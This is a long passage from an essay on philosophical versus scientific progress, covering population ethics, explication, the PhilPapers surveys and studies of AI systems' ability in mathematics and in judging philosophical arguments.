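In the same paper, Arrhenius proved that any ranking based on welfare that avoids the repugnant conclusion must violate at least one of three other plausible principles, so no amount of cleverness could prevent such failures. In *Rejection of the Impossibility Theorem for Theory X*, Hyde hopes to overturn this result because it rules out the theory Parfit was looking for.

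Some philosophers had a simpler reply, which was to accept the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore proved a theorem that doesn't assume we must avoid it. It has five conditions, which in plain words are roughly these:

- *Egalitarian dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.
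- *Non-extreme priority.* A slight gain for one person matters no more than giving some large number of people excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living.
- *Non-elitism.* Making one well-off person slightly worse off is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to her new level.
- *Weak non-sadism.* Some number of miserable lives is bad enough that adding them is never better than adding people with lives worth living, however many.
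- *Weak quality addition.* Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

No ranking of populations satisfies all five. Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare has to give up the last. A million lives at 100 total 100 million, but a million lives at −100 and 300 million lives at 1 total 200 million. The second population therefore ranks higher, even though a million of its people live in torment and the rest have lives barely worth living. Many people who can accept the repugnant conclusion still find this unacceptable.

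Philosophers have also questioned the theorem's assumption that a finite number of slight steps can lead from an excellent life to one barely worth living. If we deny this and hold that enough excellent lives outweigh any number of mediocre ones, all five conditions can hold together. But then a small loss somewhere on the way down must make an enormous difference. Others have answered that the conflict returns for risky choices, and nearly all real choices are risky.

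So people know exactly which combinations of principles are impossible and the drawbacks of each way out, but not which principle to give up. The proof can't settle that, just as no theorem could settle whether Savage and Allais should keep the independence axiom.

In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and 28 other philosophers, economists and demographers published a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*. They agreed that a theory can be adequate without avoiding the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the main aim of research. Their reasons differed. Some thought the conclusion true, some were unsure but thought it would hardly matter, and others thought it made no sense. Critics on an online forum compared the statement to a petition and complained that it offered little new argument. A defender answered that repeating good reasons is worthwhile if a field has ignored them.

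The statement is some evidence of what experts believe, but it doesn't show how many would have refused to sign. Two years later, opponents of integrated information theory also collected signatures. By contrast, anyone who doubted that the halting problem is unsolvable could check the proof, so nobody needed signatures to establish it.

### Why have these questions stayed?

Perhaps progress on these questions is slow because nobody can check the answers. Moral philosophers can't learn from failed predictions as scientists do. A world of a billion mediocre lives would look the same whether or not it was better than a world of a million excellent ones. Similarly, if somebody calculated phi for an octopus, we couldn't check whether the octopus felt as much as the number implied. This explanation is a good one, but it can't be complete. Mathematicians came to accept Cantor's definition of size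 without any observations to check it against. The two theories in the Cogitate experiment made testable predictions, and both theories survived even though some of those predictions failed.

A lack of agreed starting points fits those facts better. Turing could begin from what everyone already believed about clerks, but Tononi begins from experience and his critics begin from what the brain does, so each side thinks the other has left out the main thing. The disagreement extends to AI, where Seth, Ned Block and Tononi argued in *Nature* in 2026 that computers are unlikely to be conscious however intelligent they become. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that they use "intelligence" to mean the performance of any function. If every ability counts as mere intelligence, no test of what an AI can do could be evidence that it is conscious, and the two sides would still disagree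 whatever the results.

In population ethics, most people find all five of Arrhenius's conditions attractive but disagree about which matters least. They also disagree about whether there is still a problem. Knutsson (2024) thinks that population ethics isn't especially difficult and that others have already published largely correct answers. Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion may agree but have quite different answers in mind.

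Cantor also had to choose between two attractive principles, and mathematicians came to agree with his choice because it led to so many results. By the same standard, adding up welfare should have been accepted long ago. It is exact, simple and easy to apply, and does badly only on Carnap's criterion of similarity to what people meant before. Mathematicians could tolerate a surprising concept of size, but people who want to know which future is better can't so easily accept a definition of "better" that conflicts with what they care about, since that was what they were asking about.

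The third possibility is that there is no fact to find. The economist John Quiggin argues in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) that utility is a theoretical construct for comparing ways to share out resources, "not a number in people's heads". If so, it makes little sense to ask which of two imaginary worlds contains more of it. Our moral judgements also developed among small groups of people who already existed, and there is no obvious reason for them to extend to a consistent ranking of all possible populations. That would explain why decades of careful work have mainly produced proofs that these judgements conflict.

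Parfit (2016) argued that people who deny that outcomes can be better or worse in any impersonal sense have to say that a world full of suffering would be no worse than one in which everyone had a very good life. He called this "another Repugnant Conclusion". One could avoid this objection by claiming only that some comparisons have no answer, but Arrhenius's theorem is not itself evidence for that claim. The theorem shows that several beliefs contradict one another, which means that at least one is false, but the others may all be true.

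Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish take a similar view of consciousness. They hold that the brain misrepresents its own activity as having a special inner quality, so scientists need to explain only why we are convinced that this quality exists. Biologists once looked for a vital force in living things, and stopped when they could explain growth and reproduction without one. Pain is harder to give up than a vital force, because most people would find it very hard to believe that there is no fact about whether a patient on an operating table feels the knife. The "no fact" explanation is therefore more plausible for comparisons of enormous imaginary populations than for consciousness.

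The lack of agreed starting points seems to be the main reason that consciousness and ethics have not left philosophy, and the lack of ways to check answers helps to explain why the disagreement lasts. The long delay is poor evidence that there is nothing to find, because people argued about the sizes of infinite collections for a thousand years before Cantor found a way to compare them.

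## What the cases show about philosophical and scientific reasoning

Cantor's success shows that a thousand years of argument can end, but it is only one case. Set side by side, the seven questions look like this:

| Question | Dispute beforehand | Step taken | Reasoning behind it | Time until others accepted it | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | Are there as many squares as whole numbers? | Cantor's pairing definition and his proofs | Choosing between two attractive principles, then proof | About 26 years | Which axioms sets obey |
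| Mechanical reasoning | What can a mechanical procedure do? | Turing's description of a clerk | Analysing what calculating involves, then proof | A few years | Whether minds can do more |
| Chance | How should players share an unfinished pot? | Looking only at the rounds still to come | Deciding what fairness depends on, then calculation | Weeks | What probabilities are, and which to start from |
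| Rational choice | What is a gamble worth? | Axioms for preferences | Judging which preferences are reasonable, then proof | About a decade, among economists | Whether a rational person must obey the axioms |
| Causation | How does causing differ from merely going together? | Causal graphs, with the arrows taken as given | Giving up a definition, then proof | Some 70 years from Wright's diagrams to a general theory | What causation is, and what caused a single event |
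| Consciousness | Why does brain activity come with experience? | Joint tests of rival theories | Deriving predictions, then experiment | No agreed theory yet | Almost everything except which activity goes with which reports |
| Population ethics | When is a larger population better? | Arrhenius's impossibility theorems | Stating attractive principles, then proof | No agreed answer yet | Which principle to give up |

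Most of the departures began when someone dropped a demand that earlier thinkers had made. Cantor gave up the principle that a whole is always larger than its part. Pascal ignored the rounds already played, and the people who developed causal graphs stopped trying to define causes in other terms. Turing is an exception, since he mostly wrote down what everybody already believed about how clerks calculate. In most cases, the next step was a proof or calculation that other people could check quickly. Nearly all the later disputes were about starting assumptions, such as whether a reasonable person has to obey the independence axiom.

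The cases vary widely in other ways. Mathematicians made infinity exact with little help from philosophers, while philosophers did a large share of the work on causation. Acceptance took weeks in one case and decades in others. Population ethics has theorems but no agreed answer, so exactness is not enough to settle a question. These patterns are only suggestive, because five of the seven cases were included in the table because they succeeded.

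### Finding, solving and judging

Moving a question out of philosophy involves finding a precise question, answering it, and judging whether the answer covers what people originally wanted to know. Exceptionalism could be true of one of these tasks and false of another.

Solving does not seem to work differently in philosophy than in science. Dedekind checked Cantor's proof in days, as he would have checked any other mathematics. Arrhenius is a philosopher, but his theorem works like the impossibility theorems that economists prove. An exceptionalist could answer that a question is no longer philosophical by the time anyone can solve it this way. That may be so, but then the difference between philosophy and science has to lie in finding or judging.

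Neither philosophers nor scientists have an explicit method for finding the right precise question. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, gives an example from astronomy. When astronomers discovered Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, they couldn't say whether it was a tenth planet, because "planet" had no accepted definition. They wrote one that excluded both Eris and Pluto. They needed a definition because of what they had observed, but they couldn't determine by observation which one to adopt.

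Some of the steps in the table were also found by more than one person. Post and Turing described nearly the same clerk without knowing of each other's work. Reichenbach and Suppes independently defined causes in equivalent ways, and Pascal and Fermat used different methods to reach the same value for the unfinished game. If such steps came from unrepeatable flashes of genius, we wouldn't expect two people to find the same one so often. People seem to find precise questions in a partly systematic way, though nobody can yet state it as a procedure.

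### Williamson's arguments for likeness

Williamson has tried to explain what philosophers do when they work without an explicit procedure. He argues that thought experiments, which look peculiar to philosophy, rely on an ordinary kind of judgement. He defended this view in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) and summarises it in *Armchair Philosophy* (2019). Judging an imagined case means judging what would be true if it were real, which people do all the time. We know without checking that someone standing in the middle of a forest would see a tree. We rely on such judgements whenever we compare the results of two options, so we would often choose badly if we weren't fairly good at them. Williamson sees no reason to think that the mind uses a different mechanism for philosophers' imagined cases.

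Williamson says that past experience trains our ability to apply words to imagined situations. This is convincing for a case like that of Suzy, Billy and the bottle, since we have all had experience of rocks and bottles. It is less convincing for a choice between a million excellent lives and a billion mediocre ones, because nobody has ever found out from experience which of two enormous populations was better.

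His next argument starts from mathematics, since mathematicians, like philosophers, work from the armchair. Proofs need first principles, and people have doubted every one proposed. Bertrand Russell concluded in 1907 that we believe the premises of mathematics "because we can see that their consequences are true", much as physicists believe a general law because of what it explains. Philosophers can argue for a theory in the same way, by showing that a few simple principles explain many separate facts. Kolmogorov gave this kind of reason for his last axiom when he said it had proved useful.

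Williamson's argument about models, in *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method* (2018), is the most original of the three. He observes that most scientists study things too messy for laws without exceptions, though people who contrast progress in science with deadlock in philosophy usually imagine scientists discovering such laws. Even "all tigers are striped" is false, because some tigers are albinos. So biologists build simplified models instead. One well-known model uses two equations to relate the growth of fox and rabbit populations to the current numbers of each. It allows for 199.5 rabbits and ignores the grass they eat, yet it explains why both populations keep rising and falling, and why they don't do so together.

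Philosophers build models too. Suppose a lottery has 100,000 numbered tickets and one winner, and you decide to accept any statement that is at least 95 per cent probable. You accept that the winning number is above 5,000 and, separately, that it is no higher than 95,000. But the probability that both are true is only 90 per cent, so you refuse to accept that the number lies between 5,001 and 95,000, even though this follows from the two statements you accepted. With enough tickets, the same problem arises for every threshold except 0 and 100 per cent. Real lotteries are more complicated, but adding the complications would only hide the problem.

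Carnap's work on the word "possibly" is a more ambitious example. "Napoleon won at Waterloo" and "5 is more than 6" are both false, but only the first could have been true. So knowing whether X is true isn't enough to tell whether "possibly X" is true. Carnap's solution was to consider whether X is true in each possible situation, and this led to the possible-worlds semantics that linguists took over. Williamson thinks philosophers have greatly underestimated their own progress because they don't count better models as progress.

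Stoljar (2019), in *Williamson on Laws and Progress in Philosophy*, agrees but argues more generally that scientists and philosophers both make progress by giving better information about what depends on what, and that building a model is one way to do so. He notes that in the 1950s and 1960s some people could have argued that historians make no progress because they discover no laws. That would have been a bad argument, because historians do explain what caused particular events, and he thinks the same argument about philosophy is bad for the same reason.

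Williamson also recommends models because they limit the damage from a mistaken judgement. Philosophers tend to drop a theory as soon as they accept a counterexample to it. If they misjudged the counterexample, they may have rejected a true theory, and they seldom return to it. A model is given up only when somebody builds a better one, which has to reproduce the old model's successes as well as avoid its failures.

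### What corrects a mistake

Even if all this is true, philosophers might still not find out when they are wrong. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* suggests that philosophy is distinctive in how easily people get stuck in wrong answers. Contradictions are harder to notice than in mathematics, and reality often "doesn't push back".

The two models above show the difference. Biologists can check the equations for foxes and rabbits against counts of real animals. The lottery calculation is beyond dispute, but it shows only that we can't both accept every claim that is probable enough and accept everything that follows from the claims we have accepted. Philosophers still have to decide which principle to give up, and they can't settle that by counting anything.

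Williamson points out that some scientific models don't predict measurements either. Biologists who wonder why animals don't have three sexes can't observe three-sex species, so they model hypothetical ones and look for problems. But they can test the same ideas about inheritance and survival on real species. Mathematics supports Williamson's point better, since nobody tests an axiom of set theory in a laboratory. Mathematicians find their mistakes through proof instead, as when Russell's contradiction forced set theorists to change their assumptions. Philosophers can be corrected in this way once they have made a question precise, but this happens much less often before then.

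In his review of *Philosophical Methodology*, Stoljar (2025) defines anti-exceptionalism as the view that philosophy has the usual goals of a discipline, uses the usual methods, and can reasonably expect some success. Williamson's arguments are mainly about methods, and they leave open how much success those methods will bring where mistakes are hard to detect. A discipline can use the same methods as others and still improve more slowly if its mistakes are harder to detect.

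A related doubt concerns Williamson's claim that philosophy advances through many small contributions. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), a paper for the Aristotelian Society, notes that it is strange for philosophers to have divided the big questions into ever smaller and more technical ones, as if they meant to rely on one another's findings, when many of them doubt that anyone should settle a philosophical question by taking an expert's word for it. A chemist can look up a boiling point instead of measuring it again, but if each philosopher has to re-examine everything a result depends on, small results will add up much more slowly.

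### Does explication change the subject?

The difference between philosophy and science is most visible when people judge whether a precise answer addresses the original question. Scientists can often drop the original question. The astronomers who redefined "planet" wanted a principled classification, and public attachment to Pluto didn't matter for that purpose. Strawson objected to Carnap that philosophers often can't drop the original question. He compared explication to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

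Pinder shows that Strawson had an argument behind this remark, though people usually reduce his objection to the remark alone. For Strawson, a typical philosophical problem is a piece of reasoning that seems sound but leads to an unacceptable conclusion. To solve it, you have to show where the reasoning goes wrong and why it seemed right. Pinder's example is a plate that feels warm to one person and cold to another. It can't be both, and there is no reason to say that only one of them is mistaken, so it seems that the plate isn't really warm or cold. If they talk about temperature instead, the puzzle can't arise, because a thermometer may show that one of them has misjudged it. But they still don't know what was wrong with the reasoning about warmth.

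One could also invent a concept much closer to the old one. For example, "warm" might mean whatever feels warm to a typical healthy person at room temperature. Strawson agreed that this could help, but he thought the useful part would be the explanation of how the new concept resembles the old, and that one could give this explanation without the new concept.

Carnap replied to Strawson that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but crude. Nobody criticises a bacteriologist for using a microtome, an instrument that cuts very thin slices, instead of a pocketknife. Patrick Maher, who defends explication, thinks this reply fails because the bacteriologist's problem was never about pocketknives, whereas the philosopher's problem is about ordinary concepts. He offers a better reply, which is that we can prove something about the exact concept, translate the proof back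 into ordinary words, and see whether it still seems sound. Pinder points out that this requires keeping the old concept alongside the new one, but Strawson was objecting to replacing it.

Strawson's standard is demanding, but some of the departures meet it. Cantor's theory also explains why Galileo's squares were puzzling, since people had no reason to separate the two principles about size until they considered infinite collections. Causal graphs likewise show why the kidney stone totals were misleading, and Turing hardly changed the subject.

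The objection is much stronger for consciousness. Giving a map of brain activity to someone who asks why pain hurts is very like giving them Strawson's textbook, because it leaves out the part they plainly wanted explained. So explication changes the subject by different amounts in different cases, and how much this matters depends on whether people wanted the part it leaves out.

This is the best evidence for exceptionalism in the seven cases, but it supports exceptionalism about certain questions more than about disciplines, because the same trouble appears inside physics. Physicists agree on how to calculate with quantum mechanics but have argued for about a century over what the calculations describe. They seem no better placed than philosophers to judge whether a successful theory gives us the knowledge of the world we wanted.

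### How much philosophers agree

Exceptionalists can also appeal to the slow pace of philosophy as a whole. Chalmers gives the most careful version of this complaint in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). He accepts that philosophers make progress, but argues that mathematicians and natural scientists have converged on the truth about their big questions far more than philosophers have about theirs, such as how mind and body are related or whether we have free will.

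Part of his evidence is the PhilPapers Survey of 2009, in which 931 philosophers answered 30 questions. Only one view, that there is an external world and we can know about it, had more than 80 per cent support. Three more had over 70 per cent: that some knowledge doesn't depend on experience, that there is no god, and that scientific theories describe a real world. On 23 of the 30 questions, the leading view had less than 60 per cent. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2014) found that philosophers had quite inaccurate beliefs about which views their colleagues held, so their impressions are a poor substitute for survey figures.

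The second survey, in 2020, had up to 100 questions, including several that formalisation had left behind:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is the continuum hypothesis definitely true or false? | Yes 38%, no 29% |
| What is causation? | A matter of what makes a difference 37%, a physical process 23%, something basic 21% |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes 62%, no 30% |
| What is the right general theory of ethics? | One based on virtues 37%, on duties 32%, on consequences 31% |

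The remaining respondents on each question gave other answers, and some chose more than one.

Opinion also moved little in the eleven years between the surveys. Among comparable departments, the largest shift on any answer was 7.5 percentage points. Some of the larger shifts were towards the majority view, such as that free will is compatible with determinism, and others were towards a minority view, such as that one shouldn't divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Among people who answered both times, most shifts were under 2 points. Still, eleven years is short compared with most of the intervals in the history of infinity or chance.

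Chalmers compares progress on the 23 problems that Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900 with progress on those in Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). By 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven, but philosophers had not reached general agreement on any of Russell's. The comparison is not quite fair, because Hilbert mostly chose questions that mathematicians could already state exactly, while Russell was writing about a subject that he himself described as the residue left when definite knowledge moves to other fields.

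Chalmers attributes the disagreement to the fact that philosophers can usually reject a premise of an opponent's argument while giving up much less than a mathematician who rejects an axiom, or a chemist who rejects a measurement that others have repeated many times. When they do, the argument leads to a more sophisticated version of the old disagreement, as Allais's lotteries did. Chalmers once asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly everyone accepts, and most of the suggestions only refuted some specific view. He agrees with Williamson that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964, but thinks they mostly learned which views fail, how ideas are connected, and the answers to smaller questions.

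### Why slow questions pile up

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, whom Chalmers quotes, concedes that the cutting edge of particle physics, where physicists also disagree about fundamentals, looks a lot like philosophy. But he says physics also has a large body of settled theory, whereas the cutting edge of philosophy is "pretty much the whole of it".

The leftover view makes philosophy hard by definition, because philosophical questions get another name once they are settled, while settled physics is still called physics. Williamson adds that philosophers tolerate so much dissent that an ingenious philosopher can always challenge an assumption behind a solution and still count as doing philosophy. Progress therefore tends to take the form of new disciplines, such as logic, that tolerate less dissent.

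An invented example shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose philosophers start with 100 open questions. Half are fairly easy to make precise, and each century 20 per cent of those still open leave philosophy. The other half are hard to make precise, and only 2 per cent of those still open leave each century. Nobody can tell in advance which group a question belongs to.

Suppose philosophy starts with 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and each century 20 per cent of the remaining easy questions and 2 per cent of the remaining hard ones leave. In the first century, philosophy loses 11 per cent of its questions. After five centuries, about 16 easy questions and 45 hard ones remain, and the rate of loss has fallen to about 7 per cent per century. The rate falls because a larger share of the remaining questions are hard (73 per cent, up from 50), even though philosophers' methods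 haven't changed and no question has become harder. Departures can therefore slow without philosophers becoming less able or reaching the limits of their way of thinking, so the slow pace of what remains is only weak evidence that philosophical reasoning differs in kind from scientific reasoning.

Past departures are also weak evidence that the rest will follow. In the example, 38 per cent of the questions leave in the first five centuries. Only about 15 of the remaining 62 leave in the next five, compared with about 24 if the same share left again. If the hard questions could never leave, about 66 questions would remain after the first five centuries instead of 62, and luck could easily make a difference of that size. We could therefore hardly tell from a count of departures whether a question will take thousands of years to settle or people will never settle it.

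Choosing a date and following the questions of that time, wherever they end up, avoids the problem of definition. Chalmers suggests starting in 1809 or 1909, after physics had left, and crediting philosophy with whatever psychology, logic, linguistics and economics have settled since. He predicts that philosophy would still come out well behind the hard sciences. That seems likely, but nobody ran such surveys in 1809. *Does Philosophy Make Less Progress than Other Academic Fields?* (Maslen 2024) concludes that we cannot currently say whether it does.

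Chalmers also objects that selection explains why philosophy contains mostly hard questions, since the easy ones leave, but not why the mind–body problem is hard. In the invented example, the 2 per cent rate was likewise assumed, not explained. Chalmers considers other explanations, namely that there are no objective answers, that people are talking past each other, that philosophical claims are too far from any data, or that human minds are badly suited to such questions. He thinks each may be partly right but that nobody has yet explained what is distinctive about these questions. One candidate is how much is lost when people change the subject, which was little for infinite collections and a great deal for pain.

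Stoljar (2017) is more hopeful. In *Philosophical progress*, he defends "reasonable optimism", the view that philosophers have correctly answered philosophical questions before and can expect to do so again. In his review, Stoljar separates the questions that mark out a topic from the big questions people ask about it at a particular time. "What is chance?" marks out a topic, and people may always have something left to ask about it. In 1494, a big question about chance was how to share the pot of an unfinished game. Pascal and Fermat later answered it, and other big questions took its place. Today's unsolved questions therefore don't show that philosophers have never solved any.

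Stoljar is right about that, and all five departures support him. But Chalmers could accept all those successes, because his claim compares philosophy with the sciences. Past successes also don't show that people can answer the remaining questions. Van Inwagen argues that they probably can't. If our intelligence were far above the level these questions require, he reasons, we would have made more progress by now, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were only just at that level. So we are probably below it. Chalmers replies that the coincidence may be real, since humans already seem to be only just clever enough for a vast range of questions in science and mathematics. He thinks neither side has a strong case. He adds that if van Inwagen is right, people might still get answers by building artificial minds more intelligent than their own.

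## What AI systems can do in philosophy and in the formal sciences

AI systems now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Philosophical ability is harder to measure because people first have to agree on what a good answer looks like. Researchers have therefore mostly tested narrower skills, such as telling a sound objection from a bad one or finding a counterexample to a definition.

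### Questions with checkable answers

In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind made headlines by reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In December 2026, the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The surge came from AI systems and from mathematicians who relied heavily on them. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Hilbert included in his 1900 list of open problems.

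OpenAI published 372 results on 6 October 2026, all from a model it had not released. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 open problems. Of the 372 results, 63 per cent solve a problem completely and another 27 per cent settle special cases. The average result took about three hours of computing. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost all of the results came from one agent working from one prompt, so people did little to steer the work.

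Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which suggests that such a model does more than search for counterexamples faster than people can. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Some of the proofs also combine ideas in ways that impressed specialists. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says he found a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems, and calls these solutions "deeply creative". Weinberg's *Those OpenAI Math Results* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found the writing so bad that nobody could read it without AI help, but still thought mathematicians had a lot to learn "from the aliens".

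AI systems are similarly good at calculations in physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, and it got 49 right. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers at first marked several of the correct answers wrong because their own solutions contained errors that the model found.

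In all these cases, somebody had stated the question exactly before the model started. The results therefore measure how well AI solves precise questions, not how well it finds them or judges whether they capture what people wanted to know. Even precise questions require some of that judgment. The proof checker Lean has verified complete proofs for 42 per cent of OpenAI's results, but it doesn't check whether the statement it verified means the same as the original problem. Somebody has to compare the two, though that is much easier than deciding whether a causal graph captures what people mean by "cause".

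### Judging philosophical arguments

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tested models on conceptual questions, where arguments can make progress even though there is no accepted method and no accessible correct answer to check against. Their idea was that people agree more about arguments than about conclusions. For example, philosophers have argued for two centuries about utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare, but both sides can see that an objection about infinite welfare hardly matters to someone who defended the view only for finite cases.

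The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts about ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, AI safety and other subjects. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target is to the text, how successful the attack is, and how good the critique is overall. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them, and other experts rated some.

One of the texts contains an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers since Hume have thought impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to the first critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the premise only reports her belief, and anyone can report a belief without sharing it.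 Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. According to a better critique, the "ought" is in the second premise, since if all her beliefs are true, we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. The same raters gave that critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored the mistaken critique 0.9 and called it "devastating". Cooper and her co-authors consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought.

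To score a model, they looked at pairs of critiques of the same text. A model that puts the two in the same order as Cooper gets no penalty. If it reverses them, the penalty is the difference between her ratings, so preferring the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument to the good one costs a full point. These are the average penalties for some of the models:

| Judge | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.080 |
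| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 0.158 |
| Guessing | 0.173 |

Guessing gets half the pairs wrong. On the same weighting, GPT-5 therefore got a little under a quarter of them wrong.

Stronger models generally judged better. This was not guaranteed, because companies train their models to please users and avoid causing harm, which could have made them too lenient with weak arguments or too reluctant to question accepted ideas.

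Extended "thinking", in which a model reasons at length before it answers, brought little gain. It reduced the error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are well within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to verify, and that the training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. They still think reasoning can be useful here, because models given a few worked examples could reason more thoroughly and avoid some of their mistakes.

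In *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of 46 tasks about arguments, assessing the quality of arguments was the hardest skill for the models tested, but asking them to reason step by step worked best for it. This is compatible with Cooper's result, because Cooper's models already wrote out some reasoning before giving their ratings, and the extended thinking was in addition to that.

The scores could overstate or understate models' ability. Long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong, and critiques written by models are mostly weak, so a model might do well just by recognising the style. But the researchers also deliberately added critiques on which their best model judges disagreed, which makes the test harder for models. The scores are also dated, since GPT-5 came out more than a year before OpenAI's October results.

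### Finding counterexamples and repairing definitions

People who work on actual causation propose a definition, look for a case it gets wrong, and repair it. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models do the same for 20 everyday concepts. One model starts with a simple definition, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend", and describes a case that doesn't fit. Another copy of that model, or a different model, repairs the definition, and the process repeats.

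Some of the counterexamples were good. Against the definition of a game as an activity done for fun, a model described a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself but is obviously playing a game. All five human raters accepted this counterexample, and so did Claude Opus 4.5, which served as an automatic judge. Another counterexample works only if children's make-believe with no fixed rules is a game. Four of the five people said it wasn't, but Opus accepted the case, appealing to what developmental psychologists and game theorists say.

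The two authors and three graduate students in philosophy judged 60 counterexamples that Opus had produced in the early rounds of playing against itself. On average, they accepted 32 per cent, while Opus accepted 60 per cent of the same cases. In 96 of the 108 instances where Opus disagreed with an individual rater, Opus had accepted the counterexample and the rater had rejected it.

The people did not agree very well with one another either. For example, they disagreed about whether the case of a mother telling her child "You left the milk out again" refuted the proposed definition of "accuse". Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 for the ten pairs of human raters, and from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus and individual human raters. Opus was much more lenient than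 the people, but it agreed with them about which counterexamples were better at least as well as they agreed with one another.

Playing for longer did not help. In one version of the experiment, three models from different companies took turns for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95 as the models added special cases, but Opus's accuracy ratings rose only slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. The share of counterexamples that Opus considered valid fell from 48 to 9 per cent, and people would probably have accepted even fewer, since Opus is lenient. By the end, the models were mostly revising definitions in response to invalid counterexamples. Showing them all the earlier rounds made little difference.

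Some definitions also changed back and forth. When Opus played against itself, the requirement that an expert must understand principles, not just have knowledge, was added and removed about four times in each game.

This result weighs against the suggestion in *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* that many copies of an AI could advance philosophy by working on small problems in parallel. More rounds made the definitions longer but not better. But the game is a crude procedure, and Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play it for 50 rounds, so we don't know how much of the trouble comes from the models and how much from the task. Human philosophers have had decades to define causation, and their repairs have also led to new counterexamples. There may be no correct short definition of "friend", and Drucker and Mahowald differ in how hopeful they are about finding such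 definitions.

### What philosophers make of AI's work

Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*. The philosophers did not find language models useful for critical thinking, partly because the models lacked memory, consistency and beliefs of their own.

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 16 philosophy scholars and students, who were interviewed every year from 2023 to 2025 and rated philosophical answers without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The participants first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and finally came to doubt on principle that it was capable of genuine philosophical thought, though they did not become more pessimistic about its performance. According to *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*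 (Weinberg, 2026), the study found that as participants recognised more of AI's formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical.

This resembles the selection effect in the leftover view. If people stop calling something philosophy once an AI can do it, AI will always seem bad at philosophy. Weinberg mentions "defensive goalpost-moving" as one explanation. The study may also have made people think harder about what they value in philosophy, such as lived experience and a willingness to question one's own concepts, which is the researchers' kinder explanation.

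The ratings are hard to interpret. In the 2025 version of the study, participants consistently found the AI's answers lacking in originality. In the 2026 version, they credited the AI with forms of originality in the blind ratings but denied in interviews that it could really do philosophy. Because the study had so few participants and its two versions summarize the results so differently, it is better evidence about how standards shift than about what the models could do.

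A current contest should provide a better test of whole essays. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley announced the first *AI Philosophy Competition*, for primarily AI-generated essays on any philosophical topic. Entrants must explain how they produced each essay, and the judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other well-known philosophers. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January. The contest will show how good the best essays are when people try hard to get good work out of AI, which may be very different from what a model writes when somebody simply asks it a question.

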